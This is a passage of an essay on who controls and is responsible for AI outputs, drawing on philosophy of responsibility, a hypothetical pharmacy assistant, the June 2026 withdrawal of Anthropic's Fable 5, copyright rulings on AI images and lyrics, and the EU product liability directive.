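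In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a car with dual controls to distinguish two kinds of control. A learner steers to the right. The instructor approves, but would have turned the car right if the learner had tried to go elsewhere. The learner has guidance control, because the car turns as a result of her own steering, which responds to reasons. She lacks regulative control, which also requires the power to make the car go somewhere else. The instructor has regulative control but does not use it.

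In version D, the developer was in the instructor's position. It had regulative control over which model answered the customer, which gave it much influence over whether the answer was right. The pharmacy was closer to the learner. It steered the model with its system prompt and choice of sources, but the old model didn't respond to them properly on this question, so the pharmacy had guidance control over most of its answers but not this one. This is probably the most accurate description of version D, because it separates the developer's control over the choice of model from control over the particular words, which nobody had.

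### Depending on someone's restraint

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the pharmacy had lost some of its freedom well before the customer asked. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends the old idea that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time.

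On this view, the pharmacy in version D depended on the developer's goodwill whether or not the developer switched models. It would have been just as dependent if the developer had acted promptly and the customer had got the right answer, and it was equally dependent in versions A, B and C. Pettit's view therefore doesn't explain what was special about version D, but it does explain why an operator with an excellent assistant might still want a notice period in its contract, or the right to keep using an old version of the model.

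Critics of Pettit, including Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They argue that a slave whose master is certain never to interfere loses few actual options, and that if the mere power to interfere made people unfree, they would be unfree in relation to almost anyone stronger than they are. The critics seem to be right about control over a single answer. If a pharmacy gets correct answers from a model 99.8% of the time, the developer's power to withdraw the model at any time doesn't lower that rate.

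But an operator planning a service for the next two years has to estimate that probability, and may have little evidence for the estimate. Pettit also objects only to power to interfere that the people subject to it can't check. A developer that must give six months' notice can still withdraw a model, but the pharmacy then has time to find another.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards released to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic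 employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. American operators lost access to Fable 5 although the order wasn't aimed at them. The government's veto over foreigners' use of the model therefore became a veto over anyone's use of it.

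The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

| Party | Before, 9–12 June | During, 12 June to 1 July | After 1 July |
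|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Could block the models, but hadn't | Blocked them; approved some US organisations for Mythos 5 from 26 June | Could presumably block them again |
| Anthropic | Could offer or withdraw the models | Could keep them withdrawn, but not restore them alone | Could offer Fable 5 to all; Mythos 5 to approved organisations |
| Operators | Could choose Fable 5 and write its system prompt | Could use other models | Could choose Fable 5 again, with stricter filters |
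| Users | Could steer Fable 5 with their requests | Could steer whatever model replaced it | Could steer Fable 5, except where a filter intervened |

Before the order, operators and users had about as much control over Fable 5's outputs as over those of any other model they couldn't download. The government wasn't guiding the model in Frankfurt's sense, at least until it learned of the Amazon report. Pettit would say operators already depended on both the government's restraint and Anthropic's, though probably few of them expected this to matter within three days.

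During the withdrawal, operators and users could not get any output from Fable 5. No prompt, setting or payment would have changed this, because a party outside their group was exercising a veto. How much they lost in practice depended on the alternatives they had. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so an operator that had tested its system prompt on one of them could have switched the same evening and kept most of its control over its own service. An operator whose product worked only with Fable 5 could not serve its users for nineteen days.

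After 1 July, the operators got back somewhat less than they had lost. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Operators who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait longer, because Anthropic restored the model on its own services first.

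The US government's power to block Fable 5 gave it influence over how the model behaves, even though it wrote none of the model's output. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. According to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models.

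The veto may have influenced other developers too. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The paper can't prove that OpenAI would have refused the request without that threat. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one, which suggests the request changed its decision. Pettit's critics find this kind of case hardest to dismiss, because the government influenced OpenAI without using export controls against it.

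For Pettit, much depends on whether anyone could check the government's power. The order came in an unpublished letter, and an essay in Harvard Law Review questions how well the export rules fit the case. One category of those rules would have covered model weights, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that created the category. The administration then wrote a framework for sharing new models with the government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the framework still hadn't been released. Operators can hardly estimate the risk of another withdrawal if they can't read the criteria.

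The Atlantic Council proposes keeping the government's veto but limiting it. The government would have to publish its criteria, give notice and allow appeals. An emergency order would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would expire after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Under these rules, Fable 5 could still have gone offline for nineteen days, but Anthropic and its customers would have known what the government had to show and how to challenge its decision.

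Operators can also reduce their dependence by downloading a model, since neither its developer nor a government can easily switch off a copy on the operator's machines. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that these models carry their own legal risks, and that a business subject to US export controls could break the rules by how it uses one.

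## Human control as a condition of responsibility

Responsibility for the pharmacy's dangerous answer to a customer seems to depend on who controlled the answer. This is because most people accept something like the Control Principle, under which people can be blamed only for what depends on factors under their control. If nobody had enough control over the answer, there may be nobody to blame for it.

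### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create this problem:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in light of them.
2. Nobody has enough control over a machine that learns, because nobody can predict what it will do.
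3. So it isn't just to hold anyone responsible for what such a machine does.

The first premise fits how people treat ordinary products. Owners learn from a manual how a device will behave, and Matthias thinks this transfers control from the manufacturer to the owner. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

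Matthias supports the second premise by comparing kinds of software. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it, but the developer of a neural network can only test it and infer what it has learned. If the network keeps learning after delivery, those tests go out of date. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the system learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable, and the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this one.

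Matthias dismisses statistics as a reply because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about the lift that stranded the executive. But we often hold people responsible for risks even when they can't predict individual harms. A company that sells a medicine can't tell which patients will react badly, yet we expect it to know how common the reaction is and to warn about it. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

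The argument is much stronger for a particular output than for the decision to offer a service. In version A, where sampling selected an unlikely token, nobody could have foreseen that this customer would get a wrong answer. But the pharmacy could have found out that about one in twenty answers to this question would be wrong.

### Many hands

Any gap in responsibility in versions B and C comes from the number of parties involved, and learning explains little of it. Suppose the pharmacy replaced the model with a simple handwritten program that looks up each pair of medicines on a web page and prints the result. A misconfigured server could still corrupt its answers, as in version B, and a stranger's edit to the page would make them wrong just as easily, as in version C.

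This is the older problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where many people and companies build a system together.

The two problems need different remedies. If Matthias is right, someone who built, owned and ran a learning machine alone would still lack control over it. When many hands are involved, the parties may have plenty of control between them but no way to combine it, so sharing what they know could help.

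Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two worries that people often confuse: that nobody is responsible, and that somebody is responsible but nobody can tell who. The pharmacy's customer certainly faces the second, because the wrong answer reads the same whether it came from a server, a page or a random draw.

Even with full knowledge, it can be unclear who is responsible. In *Responsibility beyond control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) discuss three people who each pour some of a chemical into a lake, unaware of one another. Two portions are enough to poison the lake, so nobody's act made the difference alone, just as when the host and the pharmacy both neglected a repair. Van de Poel and Sand think all three people are responsible. Like Chockler and Halpern, they ask whether the person's act would make the difference in some other scenario, such as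 one in which only two people pour. They concede that this test may be too weak. By itself, it would make almost everyone who contributed to an AI output responsible, even a novelist whose book ended up in the training data, so it must also require that the person could have expected the harm.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what designers would have to do to prevent responsibility gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics worried that a soldier might just press a button whenever a light came on, without enough information to make a real decision.

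Their account starts from guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. First, the process that leads to an action must be reasons-responsive, meaning that in a suitable range of situations, a person acting through it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An irresistible craving fails this test because an addict would take the drug however good the reasons against it. Second, the process must be the person's own, which involves accepting that their choices affect others and that others may fairly react to those choices. Someone who knowingly settles a serious matter by tossing a coin can't escape responsibility for the result by blaming the coin.

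Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and turn each requirement into a condition on the system and the people around it:

- **Tracking** comes from reasons-responsiveness. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing** comes from ownership. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person must be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

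Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different. The assistant should warn the customer if two medicines are dangerous together, but not if they are harmless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the photos of wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In version C, the assistant likewise followed a page that had matched the facts until a stranger altered it.

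A system has to track reliably enough for its purpose, but not perfectly. In version A, the assistant misses a dangerous pair about 5% of the time, which is presumably too often. In version B, tracking may be good enough for the service as a whole but still fail on the faulty server.

Tracing gives different results in the three versions. In version A, a pharmacist who knows what the temperature setting does, and accepts it, resembles the person who tosses a coin. In version C, a pharmacist who chose the page and knows that strangers can edit it also meets the condition. In version B, the host's engineers could have discovered the fault, but they may never have thought of themselves as answerable for medical advice.

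The condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A developer and a pharmacy can easily fail in the same way. The developer knows its model makes mistakes about medicines but expects operators to test it. The pharmacy accepts responsibility for the advice but trusts the model too much. The remedy may take little effort, since the developer can publish the model's error rates and a pharmacist can read them.

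The pharmacy can't learn about the servers as easily. Van den Hoven has argued that pilots should check before they fly whether their equipment will let them do their duty, and that designers must not make this check unreasonably difficult. If the pharmacy skips a test it could have run, its responsibility for a later mistake comes from that omission. But it can't test each of the host's servers separately, so a host that doesn't disclose known faults takes on more of the responsibility.

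### One model, thousands of operators

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons a system has to track. This matters more for a general-purpose model than for a weapon used by one army, because thousands of operators want different things from the model. The pharmacy wants a warning about every dangerous pair. The operator of a writing tool may want a character in a crime novel to give bad advice, and a hospital may want details about doses that the pharmacy has forbidden. No fixed behaviour suits all three, so the model has to respond to each operator's reasons as set out in that operator's system prompt. A model that follows the developer's rules but ignores the pharmacy's prompt may still be under meaningful human control, though not the pharmacy's.

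Operators can also be wrong. Suppose the pharmacist who writes the system prompt believes, from an outdated leaflet, that the two medicines are safe together. Veluwenkamp would call this belief part of a motivating reason, which is what actually leads someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the danger of the combination. An assistant that tracked the pharmacist's motivating reasons would repeat the mistake. Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons tracked must be normative, since an addict also acts on motivating reasons and lacks control only because normative reasons have no effect.

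This makes tracking less useful for assigning responsibility. The danger to the customer gives the pharmacy, the developer and the host the same reason to prevent the wrong answer. A system that responds to this danger is responding to a reason all three share, so tracking can't show which of them is responsible. The problem is smaller if some reasons belong to particular people, as a pharmacist's duty to their own customers perhaps does. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

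In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) objects that tracking only normative reasons can go too far. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has every reason not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to limit the reasons a system considers, so that the car considers road safety but not the choice of destination. An operator does something similar when it restricts its assistant to certain subjects.

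Kozlovski's main point is that reasons often don't settle what to do, even when nobody lacks information. For example, a blunt warning may frighten some customers into stopping a medicine they need, while others may ignore a gentle one. Sensible pharmacists could choose either. If operators give no instruction, the developer's training determines the tone for all of them, although thousands of pharmacists might have chosen differently. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research, but mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that people can commit to one option and so create a reason for it. An operator can do this in its system prompt if it realises there is a choice to make.

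It is also unclear how much understanding tracing requires. Kozlovski asks whether someone must understand a system's inner logic or only know how it typically behaves. The stricter requirement would probably put every large model beyond meaningful human control, since nobody fully understands how billions of weights produce an answer. A pharmacist who has tested the assistant on customers' usual questions may meet the looser one. The looser requirement seems better here, because the customers need someone who knows how often the assistant is wrong about medicines. But what the pharmacist learned by testing it on working servers doesn't apply to the faulty server in version B.

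Kozlovski also discusses a case from Baum and colleagues about Herbert, who makes hiring decisions with the help of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't, and he follows its advice to reject a candidate. He isn't to blame for the discrimination, he can't explain it, and it doesn't express his values. The pharmacy in version B is in much the same position, though in both cases other people were involved, since someone accredited Herbert's software and ran the pharmacy's server.

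### Blameless accidents and control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. They conclude that no case can meet both conditions of the definition.

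This argument depends heavily on the definition. Matthias claims that nobody has enough control to be responsible, but this claim doesn't imply that blame is fitting. One can also doubt that people have reasons to do only what they can do, since a bankrupt man seems to have a reason to repay a friend even when he can't.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why people believe in responsibility gaps. Some harms are just accidents. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, which falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. He accepts that nobody is responsible for this loss, and it isn't obvious why the loss of a vehicle that steered itself should be so different.

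In other cases, someone is to blame indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame for getting into the car. Another person can also be to blame, such as someone who sabotaged the car.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators from enablers to find out who is indirectly to blame. Their operators contribute directly to what a machine or an organisation does, as a drone pilot or a construction worker does. Enablers, such as designers, manufacturers, safety officers and regulators, make this contribution possible. The pharmacy is an operator in the sense of a company that builds a service on a model, but in their terms it is mostly an enabler. A pharmacist who approved each answer before the customer saw it would be an operator in their sense.

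They think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is a machine that can't respond to moral reasons. Its control falls short when it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver therefore has a control gap even if they don't crash, while a careful driver dazzled by the sun doesn't have one even if someone dies.

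Enablers have a duty to close control gaps. They can give people meaningful control over the system, add safety barriers, restrict where it operates or, if this ever becomes possible, make it a moral agent in its own right. Whether the pharmacy's wrong answer was a blameless accident then depends on what people did beforehand:

| Version | Blameless if | Indirect blame if |
|---|---|---|
| A: unlikely token | The pharmacy had made wrong answers acceptably rare | The pharmacy never tested how often they occurred |
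| B: faulty server | The host's tests were adequate but missed the fault | The host relied on customers' complaints |
| C: altered page | The pharmacy had good grounds to trust the page | The pharmacy knew that strangers often edited it |

The stranger in version C resembles the saboteur, and is to blame for a deliberate edit whatever the pharmacy did.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this approach would approve any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some human weaknesses that a machine need not have. The reply is fair, but someone still has to decide what the standard should be.

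The case is harder when every enabler does an acceptable job. Suppose an acceptable assistant gives a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 answers. The developer, the host and the publisher of the page each cause one dangerous answer in 2,000. Together they cause about three in 2,000, so the assistant has a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a control gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by its enablers, but each of these three can show that its own part met the standard. To avoid this, somebody must have a duty to check the whole system. The pharmacy is the obvious candidate, since it can test the finished answers.

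Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, while a control misalignment concerns whether the right parties have control. Version B seems to involve both, because the customer can't tell what went wrong and the pharmacy they rely on can't repair the server. If the host published its fault records, that would help only with the first problem.

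### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand agree that blame requires control, but they think some other kinds of responsibility require less. Suppose you suddenly slap someone during a conversation. That person can fairly ask you to explain yourself, even if it turns out that a seizure moved your arm, because they had reason to think you were in control. The pharmacy's customer can likewise demand an explanation in all three versions. In version B, the pharmacy may escape blame by showing that the host's server was faulty, but it still owed the customer an account of what happened.

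People can also be responsible for seeing to it that something happens in the future. The director of a bus company has to see to it that passengers travel safely, although no director can prevent every storm or terrorist attack. Van de Poel and Sand require only that the director knows a process that works in normal circumstances, can monitor it and step in when necessary. The pharmacy meets these conditions for the problems in versions A and C because it can test the assistant's answers and check its sources. For faulty servers, it meets them only if it can catch or avoid bad answers.

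It may be reasonable to take on such a responsibility before having the control it requires. Van de Poel and Sand describe a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She commits to making it safer and then looks for ways to do so, perhaps by organising her neighbours or running for the city council. Similarly, the pharmacy could promise reliable advice and then ask the host to report faults, or buy its own database of interactions. The promise would be unreasonable if the pharmacy had no prospect of gaining the control it needed.

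So this kind of responsibility is less independent of control than it first appears, because whoever takes it on also takes on a duty to gain control, which may compete with other duties. Taking it on is usually optional, but van de Poel and Sand think it may become obligatory if a problem is serious, if someone is unusually able to solve it, or if they already have a connection with it. Only the host can repair its servers, so once it learns that pharmacies rely on them for medical advice, it probably has to do more than keep them running.

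### Giving up control to gain it

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom van de Poel and Sand quote, sees a paradox in autonomous technology: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". If software drives more safely than people, those who want control over road safety should let it drive. Matthias describes a similar choice about a program that detects lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the program's purpose.

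The paradox disappears once we distinguish control over a goal from control over each step towards it. A pharmacy that lets an AI assistant answer its customers no longer chooses the words, but more customers may get the right advice, which is the pharmacy's goal. The pharmacy remains responsible for deciding to use the assistant.

Suppose that before it had the assistant, a pharmacist answered the phone for ten hours a day and was right 99% of the time. If questions about the two medicines arrive evenly around the clock, the assistant compares with the pharmacist as follows:

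| Who answers | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, ten hours a day | 41% | 0.4% | 58% |
| Assistant at a temperature of 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Assistant at a temperature of 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Assistant at 0.5, with 2% of requests on the faulty server | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, delegation gives the pharmacy more control if its goal is to answer as many customers correctly as possible, but less if its goal is to avoid dangerous mistakes. At 0.5, the assistant serves both goals better than the pharmacist did. But if the host then sends 2% of requests to the faulty server, the assistant gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as the pharmacist did.

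## How statutes and courts decide who controls an output

If the pharmacy's wrong answer harms a customer, a court may have to decide who owes compensation, even if philosophers disagree about who controlled the answer. Lawmakers and judges have no single definition of control over AI outputs. For example, a person can be denied copyright in a picture because they had too little control over it. Yet a company can be liable for a server fault that it had no way to detect.

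### Prompts and authorship in the United States

US officials have examined users' control most closely in copyright law, which protects expression, such as the words of a poem, but not the idea behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control over an output's expression to make them its authors. The conclusion applies to the technology generally available in January 2025, and the Office says a different one may be justified if users gain more control.

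The Office relied on older cases about people who hire others to make things. In one, a man told a printer in specific detail how to combine a set of maps. The court held that he was the author because the printer only carried out his instructions. In another, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but the court treated those as ideas, which weren't enough for authorship. The Office thinks prompts are like the charity's suggestions because the AI system determines how they are carried out.

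The Office tested this with a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper in stormy weather. The image included the cat, glasses and pipe, but not the highly detailed wood the prompt requested. An unrequested human hand held the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

One prompt is weak evidence of how much users control, and the image did match this one in several ways. But the Office can accept that users control a good deal about an image and still deny that they are its authors. Users most reliably control ideas, such as whether there is a cat, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the system, and these are closer to what copyright protects.

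Users can have a stronger claim to copyright if they supply more than a text prompt. The US Copyright Office registered an image based on an artist's own drawing of a mask and roses because the drawing was still clearly visible in the result. The registration covered only the artist's contribution. The Office also thinks that tools for regenerating a chosen part of an image can give users control over individual elements, but it decides each case on its facts.

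### The artist who revised his prompts 624 times

Many artists object that they use more than one prompt. In comments to the Office, a publishers' association compared someone who revises prompts until the output is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Office replied that revising a prompt only rolls the dice again, giving the user more outputs to choose from, and that copyright doesn't reward effort. Chance also plays a part in Jackson Pollock's splattered paintings, but Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply the paint.

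The comparison with dice suits someone who keeps sending the same prompt, like the user who wanted a lighthouse with one lit window. It is less convincing for someone who changes the prompt after seeing each result, because each change alters the odds. An artist who finds a castle too dark and adds "at noon" will probably get a brighter one. The artist is more like Dennett's pilot, who corrects a plane's course as it flies. The precision of such corrections has to be measured, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often overshot even with exact feedback.

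IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) describes Jason Allen's court challenge to the Copyright Office's refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a state art competition. Allen entered and revised prompts at least 624 times in the image generator Midjourney, then edited the result in Photoshop. The Office would probably have registered his edits, but he refused to disclaim the parts Midjourney generated. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture.

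The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. It also argues that at each stage, Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

This overlooks that Allen may have used what he learned from earlier prompts to write later ones, even if Midjourney didn't retain them. But Allen wouldn't show the Office his prompts, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody there could check how closely the image followed them. The government also says that the case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image in plain English, so even if the government wins, the ruling may settle little about the tools artists use now.

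No US court has yet decided how much direction is enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human. Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the sole author of an image and claimed no human contribution, so the court didn't need to say how much would have been sufficient. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. It also describes a lawsuit filed that May by Ankit Sahni, who had software restyle his own photograph after Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Allen's case was still pending on 25 November, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

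### Chinese courts and the test of repetition

The Beijing Internet Court had already reached the opposite result in a similar case, *Li v Liu* (2023), holding that Li was the author of an image he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024), Li selected and ordered more than 150 prompts, then kept adjusting them and the software's settings until the image matched what he had in mind.

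The US Copyright Office regards repeated revision as a sign that the user lacks control, whereas the Beijing court regarded it as evidence of authorship. Each emphasizes a different part of the process. Li revised the image until it matched his conception, but Stable Diffusion still filled in details he never specified.

Another Chinese court, in Zhangjiagang, refused copyright for images made only by entering prompts, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach since then. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim because the claimant couldn't produce complete records of how the image was made. In November a Shanghai court treated list-like prompts as mere ideas. China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on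 AI disputes in September 2026, but they don't settle whether AI-generated content can have copyright, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

Li and colleagues add that claimants weaken their case if they can't reproduce an output from the same prompts. This is a poor test of control, since Pollock couldn't have repeated a painting exactly either. A claimant could also fail it because the developer has replaced the model or because the server was busier the second time. Changes in server load led one question about Richard Feynman to produce 80 different texts.

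People can also pass the test without controlling much. Midjourney lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, and the same prompt with the same seed gives nearly identical images. A user who types 123 can repeat an image without having known at all what 123 would produce. Records of the process seem to be better evidence of control, because they can show whether the image changed in the direction the user wanted.

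### Song lyrics in Munich

People also go to court over who is responsible when an output copies someone else's work. GEMA, a German music rights organisation, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple requests. According to PwC, OpenAI argued that its models produce outputs only in response to prompts, so the user who writes the prompt makes the output and is responsible for it.

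The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument in November 2025. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the judges reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' design and for what they had memorised. In their view, the models generated the specific content, while the users had only entered simple prompts.

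OpenAI was right that no lyrics would have appeared without a request. Users also chose the song, but a choice among nine songs carries at most 3.2 bits of information, and the words came from the model's weights. The judges gave more importance to the party that supplied the words than to the one that chose the song.

Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports that the court ruled that simple prompts don't transfer liability to the user. The result might be different if a user pasted in a song and told ChatGPT to repeat it, because the words would come from the user and most of the judges' reasons would no longer apply.

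The ruling also doesn't separate developers from operators, since OpenAI was both. If the pharmacy's assistant recited one of the nine songs to a customer, the judges' reasoning would apply mainly to the developer, because the pharmacy didn't choose the training data or train the model. But the pharmacy did offer the assistant to the public, and a court might hold it responsible for that.

The judgment wasn't final when the European Audiovisual Observatory described it, and the Observatory thought OpenAI would very likely appeal. Higher courts may therefore see the user's role differently.

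The Munich judges and the US Copyright Office agree that someone who enters a short prompt has little control over the exact result. They draw different conclusions from this because authorship and liability have different thresholds. OpenAI's influence over the lyrics was enough to make it liable for copying them, but US law wouldn't make the company or its model the author of a new poem that ChatGPT wrote by itself.

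### What EU law counts as a manufacturer's control

The pharmacy's customer wants compensation for an injury. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), may help. It covers software as well as physical goods, and according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products placed on the market that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

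The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. However, the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a court would have to decide whether defective software harmed the customer or whether the answer was just wrong information, like a misprint in a book. The rest of this discussion assumes that it was defective software.

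Manufacturers are liable for defective components that are within their control, and the directive defines this control broadly. A manufacturer has it if it does any of the following:

- it adds or connects a component to the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so;
- it modifies the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so;
- it is able to supply software updates, directly or through another company.

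In version B, the pharmacy couldn't see or repair the server fault. The fault may still be legally within its control if it offers the assistant under its own name, because it would then probably count as a manufacturer, and it agreed to run the assistant on the host's servers. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, from the original proposal, gives the similar example of a navigation system that depends on a continuous supply of traffic data. The host may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

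The pharmacy did not control the server under any of the accounts of control discussed earlier. By consenting to use the server, it controlled whether the assistant depended on that host, but not what the server did on a particular morning. There is still good reason to make the pharmacy liable, because it can choose another host, demand test results or raise its prices to cover the risk, while the customer can do none of these things. Van de Poel and Sand similarly accept that people can take on responsibility before they have the control they need to fulfil it.

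### Updates after a sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from software, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within the manufacturer's control.

In Version D, the developer was able to supply the corrected model, so the old one remained within its control. The developer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the old model met the standards in place when it was released. Under the directive, the ability to supply the correction counts as control even if nobody was paying attention that morning. But the customer would still have to show that the old model was unsafe, since a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

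Operators can become manufacturers by changing a product. Suppose the pharmacy downloads a model and retrains it without the developer's involvement, and the retraining creates a danger the developer hadn't foreseen. The pharmacy then counts as the manufacturer of the modified model, except for defects in parts its changes didn't affect.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence in some cases. This defence is narrower than Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines, because it concerns the defect and not the particular output. It would probably fail in version A, where testing would have revealed the error rate.

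### Many parties and one injured customer

The directive deals with the problem of many hands by letting the customer claim the full amount from any company that is liable for the damage. The companies can then seek contributions from one another under national law. Contracts can limit what the companies owe each other but not what they owe the customer, so a pharmacy that pays for a host's fault might not get all its money back.

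A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. In version C, Hart and Honoré would ask whether the stranger's deliberate edit stopped the pharmacy's instruction from being a cause, but under the directive the pharmacy can't reduce what it owes by blaming the stranger if a defect in the assistant was also a cause. The pharmacy could still argue that the assistant had no defect, perhaps because relying on a well-kept page was safe enough. The customer's own fault can also reduce the payment.

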